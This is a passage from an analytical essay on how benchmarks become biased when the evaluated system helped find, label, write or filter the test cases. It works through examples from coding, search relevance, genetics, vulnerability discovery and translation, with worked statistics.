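The new test found an estimated 1,950 of 2,040 real positives, a sensitivity of 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. Scoring it against the original reference would have given 90%. Correcting only the disagreements would have given 98.6%, which is closer but still too high. The method used the resolver 800 times, whereas comparing the new test directly with the resolver would have taken about 1,450 uses for the same precision.

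For a list of software faults, the first three groups are easy to sample. The fourth is all the code where the system found no fault and the list includes none. Checking enough of it to find the rare undetected faults takes far more work than retesting 200 specimens.

### Benchmarks checked where models fail

In coding benchmarks, the disputed sample is the set of tasks a model fails, since either its solution or the test that graded it is wrong. Auditors looking for flawed tasks naturally begin with these failures. Few people look further at the tasks a model passes, because its solution and the test agree.

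OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of this kind. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks taken from problems that developers reported and repaired in Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the repair, and must change the code to pass tests that the model can't see, which come from the developers' repair. Three software engineers reviewed each task before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

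For the new audit, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One task asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code, and its tests tried to load a function named "get_annotation". The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another one fails.
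- In 26 tasks, the tests covered more than the description. The developers of a mathematics library had fixed three problems in one change. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.
- The remaining 7 had various other flaws.

The choice of tasks suited OpenAI's question, which was why progress had slowed and whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, leaving the best models almost no room to improve. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same, but it did not publish corrected scores.

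Corrected scores would have repeated the mistake of discrepant analysis. Suppose model A passes 362 of 500 tasks, or 72.4%. Auditors examine the 138 tasks it failed, find that 82 are flawed, and remove them. A's score is now 362 out of 418, or 86.6%. Removing a failed task can only raise the score, just as moving a sample from b to a can only raise sensitivity.

Suppose that model B also passed 362 tasks, but that half of its failures were on tasks A had passed. B failed 41 of the 82 flawed tasks and passed the other 41, perhaps by guessing the details that the tests demanded. Removing the flawed tasks leaves B with 321 passes out of 418, or 76.8%, almost ten points below A, although their original scores were the same. The 69 tasks that B failed and A passed may include just as many flawed ones, but nobody has checked them because A didn't fail them.

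A's passes need checking too, since a test can be too weak as well as too strict. If weak tests let through wrong solutions to 36 of the 362 tasks A passed, its correct score on the 418 remaining tasks would be 78%.

The audit's main figure, that 59.4% of tasks are flawed, also applies only to the 138 tasks that the auditors selected. Of all 500 tasks, the audit established that at least 82 (16.4%) are flawed, and it gave no estimate for the 362 it left out.

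#### Looking for errors in both directions

After leaving SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes this broader audit, which also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. An automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed the 286 separately. In one, AI agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, reviewed the tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own views before seeing any of the automatic analysis.

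The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The two groups differed most over weak tests. The engineers judged these to be the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). OpenAI describes the agents' labels as conservative. They are conservative about the number of broken tasks, but not necessarily about scores, because strict tests make models look worse than they are and weak tests make them look better. An evaluator who repaired only the flaws the agents found would leave many that benefit models, including those from OpenAI, whose system did the checking. The comparison doesn't show that the agents were biased towards OpenAI's models. They may have missed weak tests because an incomplete solution is hard for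 a model to notice, whether it is writing the code or reviewing it, which would have the same effect on scores as bias.

### A second opinion from the same model

People can't check every find when a discovery pipeline produces thousands, so developers often use another copy of the model that produced them. The second copy catches some mistakes because it starts afresh and has only one report to consider. But it has the same training and much the same blind spots, so an argument that misled the first copy may well mislead the second.

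Suppose a system files 100 reports of software faults, and 80 of the faults are real. One checker makes its mistakes independently of the system, and another tends to make the same mistakes as the system. Both accept 76 of the 80 real faults, but they accept different numbers of the 20 false reports.

| Checker | Real faults accepted | False reports accepted | Apparent precision of the system | Accepted reports that are real |
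|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes independent mistakes | 76 | 2 | 78% | 97% |
| Makes the same mistakes | 76 | 14 | 90% | 84% |

The system's true precision is 80%. The worse checker gives it the higher score and also produces the less accurate list of faults. Of the 90 accepted reports, 14 are wrong. If a benchmark builder uses all 90 as reference answers, the system will probably get credit for repeating those 14 errors, while a rival that finds all 76 real faults and correctly leaves out the other 14 gets a recall of 84%. Adding more cases from the same pipeline would not help, since the share of wrong answers would stay the same.

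This harm differs from the effect of an incomplete list. If a list merely leaves out faults, its entries are still all true, and its builders can add the faults that others find. False entries, however, penalise a system for being right, and the penalty grows as competing systems get better at avoiding the original system's mistakes.

In Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, Claude Mythos Preview wrote the reports and another copy of the model checked them. The two copies could make the same mistakes, but that risk was small for memory errors, because a conventional tool had already determined whether the bug was real. The second copy's judgment mattered more for assessing a bug's severity and for confirming flaws in a program's logic, which such a tool doesn't detect.

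Anthropic also had human specialists review 198 of the reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. That is good evidence about the ratings of reports like those 198, but no evidence about the reports that the confirming agent had rejected, some of which may have described real and serious bugs. To measure how many real bugs were rejected, specialists would have to examine a random sample of the rejected reports. It would also help if they rated each bug before seeing the model's rating, as the engineers did in the SWE-Bench Pro audit.

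### Language models that rank and judge

Research on search engines offers direct evidence about shared mistakes, because language models now both rank documents by relevance to a query and judge which documents are relevant. Evaluators use those judgments as the correct answers when they score the rankers. If one model estimated relevance in the same way for both jobs, it would mark as relevant the same documents it had ranked at the top, and could get a perfect score however inaccurate its estimates were.

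TREC's 2024 competition on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions with the help of retrieved documents, used both human and automatic judgments. The automatic ones came from UMBRELA, an openly available judge built on a language model. Clarke and Dietz showed how an entrant could exploit it. According to *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025), the pair built their entry with the same approach that the organisers had used to pool documents and label them automatically. The entry came 5th under automatic judgment and 28th under human judgment, according to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025).

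Clarke and Dietz designed the entry to expose the weakness, so the drop of 23 places doesn't indicate how an ordinary system would fare. But it does show that an entrant who knows how the judge works can gain a lot, and a developer who builds a ranker and an evaluation from the same components could do so by accident.

Balog and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the bias also appears without such a design. They used queries and human judgments from TREC's 2019 and 2020 deep learning competitions, and compared language models of different sizes from one family as judges. They also included artificial "oracle" rankers to control the conditions. The judges accepted documents more readily than people did and were significantly biased towards rankers based on language models, an effect that earlier researchers had predicted but not measured. The judges also had trouble detecting small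 but statistically significant differences between systems. In a preliminary experiment, they showed no bias for or against AI-written text, contrary to some earlier studies.

An automatic judge's leniency does not necessarily change how systems rank, because it can raise every system's score by a similar amount. But a bias toward one type of ranker does change the ranking, so an evaluator who relies on a biased judge to compare a keyword search engine with one that uses a language model could pick the wrong one.

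#### Why good overall agreement can mislead

There is also strong evidence in favour of automatic judges. In the 2024 competition, UMBRELA's ranking of systems correlated well with the human judges' ranking. Rahmani and colleagues compared 42 sets of automatic labels, made by eight teams and the organisers of a shared challenge, and found that many produced fairly consistent rankings of the systems even though the absolute scores differed.

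Correlation across a whole field of systems is an easy test to pass, though. Researchers often measure it with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so perfect agreement gives 1. With 40 systems there are 780 pairs. If a judge reversed the order of the top five and ranked the rest correctly, only 10 pairs would be wrong, and tau would still be 0.97. Balog and colleagues point out that competitions include dozens of systems of very different quality, whereas a developer usually wants to choose between a few good ones. Clarke and Dietz found that automatic judgments agreed poorly with human ones for the top systems.

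Human judgments are also an imperfect reference, as culture was for chlamydia, so when a model and a person disagree about a document, the model may be right. Microsoft chose the instructions for Bing's automatic judge by comparing the judge's labels with feedback from real searchers, and found that the judge could do substantially better than hired human judges. Some of the apparent bias towards rankers based on language models could therefore reflect real quality that the human labels miss.

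Comparing the model with hired judges can't settle that question, because it only measures agreement. Microsoft had a third source, the people who had typed the queries and knew what they wanted. It also continues to compare the automatic labels with those of trained assessors. Just adding people to the process may achieve less. In the 2024 competition, the organisers let human judges edit labels the model had suggested, and saw no obvious benefit over using the model alone.

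### Labels that include the prediction

A system's output can also be one of several pieces of evidence used to decide the correct answers, which makes its influence harder to see. This is a well-established problem in genetics. Everyone carries many small differences in their DNA, called variants, and laboratories decide which of them cause disease. Computer programs predict whether a variant is likely to be harmful, partly from how much the affected stretch of DNA differs between species. Researchers test these programs against variants that laboratories have already classified, but the laboratories may have used the programs' predictions to classify them.

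The 2015 guidelines from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology set out how laboratories should combine evidence. Each piece of evidence has a strength, such as "strong", "moderate" or "supporting", and a prediction counts as supporting evidence. One strong and two supporting pieces are enough to classify a variant as "likely pathogenic", meaning that it probably causes disease, but with only one of those supporting pieces it remains "uncertain". A prediction of harm can therefore change the classification from "uncertain" to "likely pathogenic". Two supporting pieces of evidence that a variant is harmless are enough for "likely benign", and a prediction can be one of them.

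Benchmark builders normally leave out uncertain variants because these have no correct answer. A borderline variant therefore enters the benchmark only if the predictor that the laboratory used agreed with the other evidence, so that predictor will always be scored as correct on the borderline variants in the benchmark.

This can distort a comparison between predictors. Suppose a benchmark has 1,200 variants. Laboratories classified 900 without using any predictor, and predictor P's output decided the classification of the other 300. P is actually correct on 80% of the variants in each group. A newer predictor, Q, is correct on 90%, and its errors are independent of P's.

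| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Matches among the 900 variants classified without P | 720 | 810 |
| Matches among the 300 variants classified with P's help | 300 | 222 |
| Score on the benchmark | 85% | 86% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 90% |

Q's real lead of ten points has shrunk to one. Q loses marks on the 300 variants mostly because it correctly disagrees with P's errors, which have become the official answers. Actual classifications also rest on other evidence, so fewer should be wrong than in this example, and the distortion should be smaller. It would be larger for a benchmark of mostly borderline variants.

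The FDA warns against the same practice in medical testing. It says that comparing a new test with a diagnosis based partly on that test's own result can be misleading, because agreement will tend to be too high. If experts must create a new standard for a condition, the FDA recommends that they do so independently of the new test's results, and ideally before anyone collects a sample. In genetics, choosing a predictor that no laboratory has used does not fully solve the problem, since it may rely on much the same information as older predictors and share their errors. Keeping the benchmark's variants out of a predictor's training data does not help either, because that addresses a separate problem, which geneticists call type 1 circularity.

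If laboratories recorded which evidence they used, a benchmark builder can remove the predictions and classify each variant again. Some variants will then go back to "uncertain" and have to be dropped from the benchmark. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but they cover only variants whose other evidence was strong enough on its own. Those variants may be easier or harder to predict than the ones patients and doctors most need help with.

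## How the finder shapes which cases are in the test

A test's scores depend on its mix of cases, even when every reference answer is correct and no system has seen the cases before. A finder collects more of the kinds of cases it is good at finding, so a test built from them favours systems with the same strengths.

Suppose a program contains 500 arithmetic errors and 500 places where it mishandles valid input. An AI system finds 40% of the arithmetic errors and 10% of the input faults, and somebody turns the 250 faults it found into a benchmark. Two other systems take the test. One finds each kind of fault at the same rate as the first system, and the other has the reverse rates, 10% for arithmetic errors and 40% for input faults, so each would find 250 of the program's 1,000 faults. Assume also that, within each kind, neither is more likely to find a fault the first system found than one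 it missed.

| | Faults in the benchmark | Found by the similar system | Found by the opposite system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic errors | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| Input faults | 50 | 5 | 20 |
| Score | | 34% | 16% |
| True recall | | 25% | 25% |

Neither system contributed a case, yet one scores twice as high as the other. If the builder knew that the program had equal numbers of both kinds of fault, averaging each system's scores on the two kinds would give the correct 25% for both. Usually nobody knows the real mix, but a builder can at least compare the cases that very different finders discover.

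### Bugs that agents find and bugs that maintainers fix

*PROBE* compares AI coding agents with the people who maintain software projects. The researchers copied 20 open-source Python, JavaScript or TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. They then went through the next 18 months of changes and extracted 2,457 bugs that were already in the copies and that maintainers had since fixed. Language models did most of the extraction, and the researchers rejected 12 of the 100 entries they checked by hand.

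Ten models searched the old copies without access to the later changes. An agent auditing a whole project in one session found under 1% of the listed bugs, so the researchers divided the projects into 740 groups of files and ran a separate session on each. The best run then found 20.8%.

Most of the agents' findings were not on the list, but a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of a sample of these unlisted findings. The panel had to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input. Because the judges came from some of the same model families as the agents, they could have shared the agents' mistakes. To check, the researchers graded 180 findings themselves without knowing the panel's verdicts. They agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 findings that both could decide.

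The researchers sorted all the bugs into 33 types. The table shows some of the largest differences. The agents' figures are averages over 14 combinations of model and effort setting.

| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Extreme or empty value not handled | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Wrong text-matching pattern | 1.9% | 4.7% |
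| No code for one form of a supported input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Wrong public description of a data type | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |

The agents mainly read code, which may explain why they found so many errors visible in a few lines. Maintainers more often fixed bugs that appear only in a particular environment (10.8% of their fixes, against 4.7% of the agents' findings) or that someone can spot only by looking at the output (3.8% against 0.7%). The mix of bugs was similar for all the agents, whichever company made the model.

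A benchmark built from the agents' findings would therefore contain too many arithmetic errors and too few input faults by the maintainers' standard. Adjusting the proportions would not fully correct this, because agents and maintainers also find different bugs of the same type. *PROBE* compares repeated runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in the 28 bug types with enough data. In the median type, two runs overlapped 6.3 times as much with each other as with the maintainers' fixes, and the figure was at least 2.9 in every type.

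Other models tended to find the same bugs as Luna. Another model found a listed bug 5% of the time when none of nine Luna runs had found it, and 87% of the time when all nine had. A benchmark built from Luna's findings would thus also favour other companies' agents over people and over tools that run the software instead of reading it.

The repeated runs also show roughly how much a model gains from a test built from its own findings. At medium effort, Luna found 7.6% of the bugs on the maintainers' list, but on average 57% of one run's findings turned up again in another run. The unchanged model would therefore score about 57% on a benchmark made from its first run's findings. For Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, the two figures are 15.9% and 63%. A careful builder would first remove the false reports, which could change the higher figures somewhat. The 57% and 63% are below the 100% that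 the recall formula gives a system on its own findings, because the formula counts all of them as found again.

The lower figures don't measure the models' true recall either, because maintainers have their own habits in finding bugs. They may not know about a bug, or may lack the time to fix it. The researchers estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the real bugs that agents reported would still be there in ten years. If lack of time were the only reason, the unfixed bugs would be of much the same types as the fixed ones, but they are not. The maintainers' list is a good test of whether an agent can take over some of their work, but a weaker test of whether it can find faults that nobody has run into yet.

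### Firefox: 250 trials and two bugs

A test can also use the cases a system found to measure a skill other than finding them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test based on security bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox 147 browser. After Mozilla fixed the bugs in version 148, Anthropic used the old version to measure exploitation, which is turning a known bug into a working attack.

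Each model received 50 categories of crashes, with examples, all discovered by Opus 4.6. It worked on Firefox's JavaScript engine in an isolated container, without the sandbox and other layers that protect the full browser. A model got full marks for running code of its own choice in the engine, half marks for partial control and zero for no progress. Anthropic ran five trials for each category, or 250 in total. In each trial, Anthropic told the model which category to start from, but the model could look through all the crashes and choose another.

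Opus 4.6 had produced working attacks only twice in several hundred earlier attempts. On the new test, Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic found that almost all of the successful runs relied on the same two bugs, whichever category the model had started from.

The 250 trials were therefore mostly repeated measurements on two bugs. A model that could reliably exploit just one bug might pass every trial, because it could switch to whichever bug looked most promising. A high score shows that a model can pick out an exploitable bug and exploit it consistently, but not that it could exploit most of the bugs in the set.

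Anthropic repeated the test without the crashes from those two bugs. Mythos Preview was still ahead. Over the whole evaluation, it exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, and unreliably. Sonnet 4.6 scored higher without the two bugs than with them. After reading a few of its transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had also picked out the two best bugs but couldn't finish the attack, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once those two were gone.

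The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on exploitation holds up well. If the origin of the bugs helped either model, it probably helped Opus 4.6, which found them, and Opus 4.6 still did worse. However, four bugs to one is a small sample, and bugs from another finder might be easier or harder to exploit.

The test gives no evidence of how well a model can find crashes, because every model started with the crashes already found. To compare the two models on this, a tester would have to let both search the same version of Firefox from scratch and check everything they reported.

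### A company's own finds as a benchmark

The security company AISLE built *HoF-Bench*, a test of vulnerability discovery, from vulnerabilities its own system had found. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) started from AISLE's public list of 287 vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers in 78 projects. They chose eight projects with at least five finds each and kept the finds they could confirm in one old version of each project. This left 95 vulnerabilities: 45 in C, 26 in PHP and 24 in JavaScript.

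Simecek and colleagues tested a different system from the one that had made the discoveries. They used a deliberately simple scanner with ten small, inexpensive models, and ran each model four times. They gave the scanner one to seven files to examine, always including the main vulnerable file, so it didn't have to search the project. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged whether a report described the right vulnerability. The best of the ten, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities (68%) over its four runs, and all ten together found 85.

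The 68% is a share of the vulnerabilities an AI system had already found, in files somebody had already pointed out. It is a poor guide to what share of all the vulnerabilities in these projects the scanner would find. Simecek and colleagues, who all worked for or with AISLE, say much the same. They ask readers to treat the benchmark as vendor-constructed, and have published the data so others can check their choices.

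Those choices greatly affect the score. The median model found 81% of the JavaScript vulnerabilities, 63% of those in PHP and 31% of those in C. It would therefore score less than half as high on a benchmark of only AISLE's C finds as on one of only its JavaScript finds.

Vlcek draws a stronger conclusion in *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code*, a marketing post on AISLE's website, which compares Luna's 68% with 12.1% for Snyk Code, the best of the conventional scanners. It is unclear how the 12.1% was calculated, since 12.1% of 95 vulnerabilities is about 11.5. A chart in the post also compares AISLE itself with conventional scanners on the 95 cases. That comparison is circular, because a vulnerability could enter the benchmark only if AISLE's system had found it.

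The comparison is also unfair to conventional scanners because projects such as OpenSSL and curl had been through years of human review, fuzzing and commercial scanning before AISLE searched them. As with the fuzzer AFL, developers had presumably already fixed many of the faults that those methods can find. The 12.1% therefore indicates how much a conventional scanner could still add after all that checking. Vlcek also cites a 2022 study by other researchers in which commercial scanners found 20% to 53% of real vulnerabilities. The two results come from different tools and programs, but the gap is consistent with AISLE's cases being unusually hard for such scanners.

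The maintainers of a heavily checked project may still find the 12.1% useful, because it suggests that another conventional scanner would not help them much. But the benchmark leaves out every fault that the older scanners have already helped to remove, so it can't support Vlcek's argument that AI tools should become the main source of information about vulnerabilities and that keeping the older scanners makes the whole process worse.

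### When a model writes the test

A model can also write test cases instead of finding them, and researchers have measured how much it gains from doing so. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), three models translated texts into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages for which models have little training data. Each model also made its own benchmark by writing 200 texts in each language and judging all three models' translations. The table gives each model's average rank, where 1 is best and models can tie.

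| Model that wrote and judged the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Every model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues also scored the translations with an independent program, to separate the effect of writing the test from that of judging the translations. They then compared each model's rank on its own test with its average rank on the other two models' tests.

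| | Advantage when the model only wrote the test | Advantage when it also judged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 places | 0.26 places |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 places | 0.29 places |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 places | 0.55 places |

Most of GPT-4.1's advantage came from writing the test, and most of Claude's came from judging it. The baseline comes only from the other two models' tests, so these figures measure how much a model's own test differs from those two, not how accurate it is.

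The writing effect arises partly because each model writes similar texts. Although the instructions asked for variety, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. In 22% of Gemini's texts, the same phrases were repeated many times, and Gemini translated such texts better than its competitors did. When a model had to provide a translation with its text, it also tended to write texts that were easier for it to translate. These results come from 2025 models working in languages they handled poorly. In widely used languages, all three models translated almost perfectly, and Xu and colleagues could hardly measure a bias.

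In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, including the correct answers. Each model took its own tests and those written by the others. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's score by the group's average score, then compared this ratio with the model's ratio on tests written by people. On its own test, a model's ratio was higher by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group averaged 60% on a mathematics test, a model that would normally match that average would score about 66% if it had written the test.

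They then measured three possible causes, one at a time:

| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats its own errors from the answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| It chooses topics that it is good at | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| It understands its own wording better | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The parts overlap and add up to more than the total, but wrong answers are clearly the largest part. This supports the concern about letting a system help decide the correct answers. If someone else corrects the answers, the writer still gains an advantage from choosing the topics and wording, but a much smaller one. The figure for topics is the least certain, because Yuan and colleagues used another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, instead of people to reword and answer the questions.

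These results don't apply directly to cases that a system finds. A model that writes a question can choose any topic and use its own phrasing, whereas a model that searches for bugs can only find those that exist, usually in code that others wrote. Style should therefore matter less for found cases, unless a model rewrites the descriptions, as GPT-4.1 did for CyberGym.

But a writer doesn't have to be able to answer its own question, whereas a system has to find a case before that case can be used to test how well systems find them. This selects cases much more strongly than a preference for certain topics does. The repeated runs in *PROBE*, where Luna found 57% of its own earlier finds and 7.6% of the maintainers' bugs, are a better guide to the size of that effect than the few hundredths that Yuan and colleagues measured for topics.

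### When the test consists of failures

Developers often collect cases by keeping the prompts on which a model failed. The model's score on those prompts is lower than its usual performance, so a higher score later can look like progress even when the model hasn't changed.

Language models usually give somewhat different answers each time they get the same prompt. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 prompts. One run produces about 100 failures, and the developers save those prompts as a test. They run the model on the 100 prompts again, and it fails about 10. Failures seem to have fallen by 90%, although the model hasn't changed.

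Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The 100 prompts were no harder than the other 900. The model was unlucky on them the first time, and there is no reason for it to be unlucky on the same ones again. If the developers had changed the model between the two runs, they could easily have credited the change with the whole improvement.

The effect is smaller when some prompts really are harder than others. The model fails 10% of all prompts in each row of this table:

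| The model's chance of failing | Failures in the first run | Failures when the same model repeats those prompts | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on all 1,000 prompts | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| 30% on 200 prompts, 5% on the other 800 | 100 | 20 | 80% |
| 100% on 100 prompts, 0% on the other 900 | 100 | 100 | 0% |

In general, if p is the model's chance of failing a given prompt, that prompt enters the collection with probability p and then fails again with probability p. The expected failure rate on the second run is therefore:

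average of p² / average of p

In the second row, the average of p² is 0.02 and the average of p is 0.1, which gives 20%.

Current models vary from run to run. In their test of vulnerability scanners, Simecek and colleagues ran each model four times under identical conditions. In 62% of the cases where a model found a vulnerability at least once, it missed that vulnerability in at least one other run. If a developer collected the vulnerabilities that one run missed, the unchanged scanner would find some of them when run again.

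The remedy is to rerun the old model on the saved prompts, alongside the new one, and ignore the run that produced the collection. If the old model now fails 10 of the 100 prompts and the new one fails 8, the difference is 2 failures, not 92. A difference that small could be due to chance, so the developers would need several runs of both models.

#### Weaknesses that belong to one model

Repeating the old model's run removes the effect of luck, but it doesn't make the test fair. In the last row of the table, the old model always fails the same 100 of the 1,000 prompts. Suppose a rival also always fails 100, but its weaknesses are unrelated to the old model's. By chance, both models will fail about 10 of the same prompts. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model will therefore fail all 100 prompts every time, while the rival will fail about 10.

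The developers now have the same two numbers as in the first example, 100 and 10, for a different reason. The first model really does fail all those prompts, but the rival is no better overall. To find out that each model fails 10%, the developers would have to run both on all 1,000 prompts or on a random sample of them.

This also affects a developer who retrains a model. If the new version does better on the old failures, it may have improved overall, or it may have lost its old weaknesses and gained new ones that nobody has collected yet.

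### Filtering questions against a model

Some test builders select failures deliberately, because they want questions that current models can't answer. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied what this does to comparisons. They worked with an earlier generation of language models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, and with an automatic filter named AFLite:

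1. One model, the adversary, converts every question into a list of numbers.
2. The filter trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a separate set of questions, using those numbers.
3. It removes the test questions that most of the classifiers answer correctly.
4. It repeats the process until few questions are left to remove.

Phang and colleagues used 18 models in turn as the adversary and applied the filter to four existing tests. The remaining questions were harder for almost every model, as intended. On one test, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

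Filtering also changed the ranking. When a model took a test that its own base model had filtered, it usually fell several places among the 18 and never rose. The order of the other models also depended on which adversary the researchers had used. Phang and colleagues suggest that the filter may distort the comparison, or that the scores may have been so close that a few questions were enough to change the order. Close scores can't explain why models consistently fell on their own filtered tests, since chance would have moved some of them up.

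The same pattern appeared when people wrote questions to fool a particular model. In two rounds of one such test, ANLI, the writers tried to fool RoBERTa-Large. Most models later scored about as well as random guessing on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly lower because the writers had kept the questions it got wrong. Lack of knowledge alone would have lowered its score only to the level of guessing. Phang and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because they had only two models that writers had tried to fool.

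Filtering also collects bad questions. In two of the tests, five people had labelled each question, and the questions that survived a strong adversary were the ones on which those people disagreed most. These questions might be difficult, ambiguous or wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key, and a model correctly answers 90% of the other 980. It fails 98 of the sound questions and nearly all of the 20 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 2% of the original set to about 17% of the collected failures.

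#### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and more recent example, built from questions by nearly 1,000 experts. A question went forward only if several leading models failed it or, if it was multiple-choice, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that passed this filter, and human reviewers reduced these to the 2,500 in the public set.

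By design, the models scored close to zero on these questions when the questions were selected. When Phan and colleagues tested leading models on the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. They attribute these nonzero scores to chance, since a model can fail a question once and guess it correctly the next time, and they warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

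This is regression to the mean again, but much weaker than in the example with 1,000 equal prompts, where the model succeeded on 90% of its earlier failures. Here, models still failed more than nine-tenths of the questions, so most of the questions were too hard for them and not failed by chance. The effect would be far too small to explain the much higher scores that newer models later reached. The bias against the models used in the filtering matters more when comparing models of similar ability.

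### Counting failures and estimating rates

A collection of failures doesn't show how often a model fails in use, even if the collection is large and every failure is real. Estimating that rate also requires knowing how many prompts the testers tried and how often users send similar ones.

Suppose a model fails on 5% of deliberate attacks and 0.01% of ordinary requests. Red-teamers send it 10,000 attacks and collect about 500 failures. In actual use, 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, so 10 million requests include about 1,000 attacks, which cause about 50 failures, and nearly 10 million ordinary requests, which cause about 1,000. Around 95% of the failures in use therefore come from ordinary requests, which the red-teamers' collection doesn't include.

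If the developers fixed all 500 collected failures, and those from similar attacks, failures in use would fall by only about 5%. That may be worth doing if attacks cause much more harm than ordinary mistakes. But to learn how often the model fails in use, they would need a random sample of ordinary requests, like the broadly representative one that OpenAI used for GPT-5.5.

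## Findings that return as training data or reference knowledge

A test of whether a system can find or repair something works only if the system doesn't already have the answer. That is hard to guarantee for findings, because people usually publish them. A software fault might take this path:

1. A discovery pipeline or a person finds a fault in a program.
2. The maintainers repair it and publish the repair, often with a description. The fault may also get an entry in a public database such as CVE or OSV.
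3. A developer trains a new model on public text that includes the repair, or a system gains access to the database entry.
4. A benchmark builder gives the system the old version of the program and asks it to find or repair the same fault.

Test cases or their answers can reach a system before the test, as training data or reference knowledge. This is called contamination, and it can raise the score of the system that found the cases, its successor or an unrelated rival.

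Suppose a system could solve a share r of the cases by its own ability, and remembers the answers to a share m. If it is no more likely to remember easy cases than hard ones, then:

score = m + (1 − m)r

A system that can solve 40% of the cases and remembers 30% of the answers scores 58%, which is higher than a better system that can solve 50% and remembers none. Memory inflates the score by m(1 − r), where m is the share of answers the system remembers and r is the share of cases it can solve without memory. The inflation is therefore smaller for a system that can solve most of the cases.

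Researchers can't easily measure how one training document affects a large language model's score, because retraining the model without that document would cost too much. They can measure the effect of a database entry more easily, by deleting the entry and running the test again.

### A patient's own case report

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Observed, Curated, Reused*, did this with programs that help to diagnose rare diseases. The programs rely on the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a public catalogue with a symptom profile for each disease. Every entry in a profile cites its source, often a doctor's published report about a patient. Benchmark builders turn the same reports into test cases, with the patient's symptoms as the input and the published diagnosis as the correct answer. A program may therefore have to match a patient to a profile that HPO's curators wrote partly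 from the report about that patient.

The main program in the study ranks diseases by a measure called Resnik similarity:

1. It gives each symptom a weight of −log((n + 1) / (N + 1)), where N is the number of diseases and n is the number of profiles that contain the symptom or a more specific form of it. Rare symptoms therefore weigh more.
2. For each of the patient's symptoms, it finds the entry in a disease's profile that shares the most heavily weighted category with it. Two different thumb defects, for example, might share the category of thumb abnormalities.
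3. It divides the weight of the shared category by the weight of the patient's symptom, so an exact match gives 1.
4. It averages the results over all the patient's symptoms and ranks the diseases by this average.

Suppose a patient has four symptoms, and their best matches in the correct disease's profile score 1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so a wrong disease with an average of 0.7 ranks higher. If curators then copy all four symptoms from the patient's report into the profile, every match scores 1 and the correct disease gets the highest possible average.

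#### Four tests of every case

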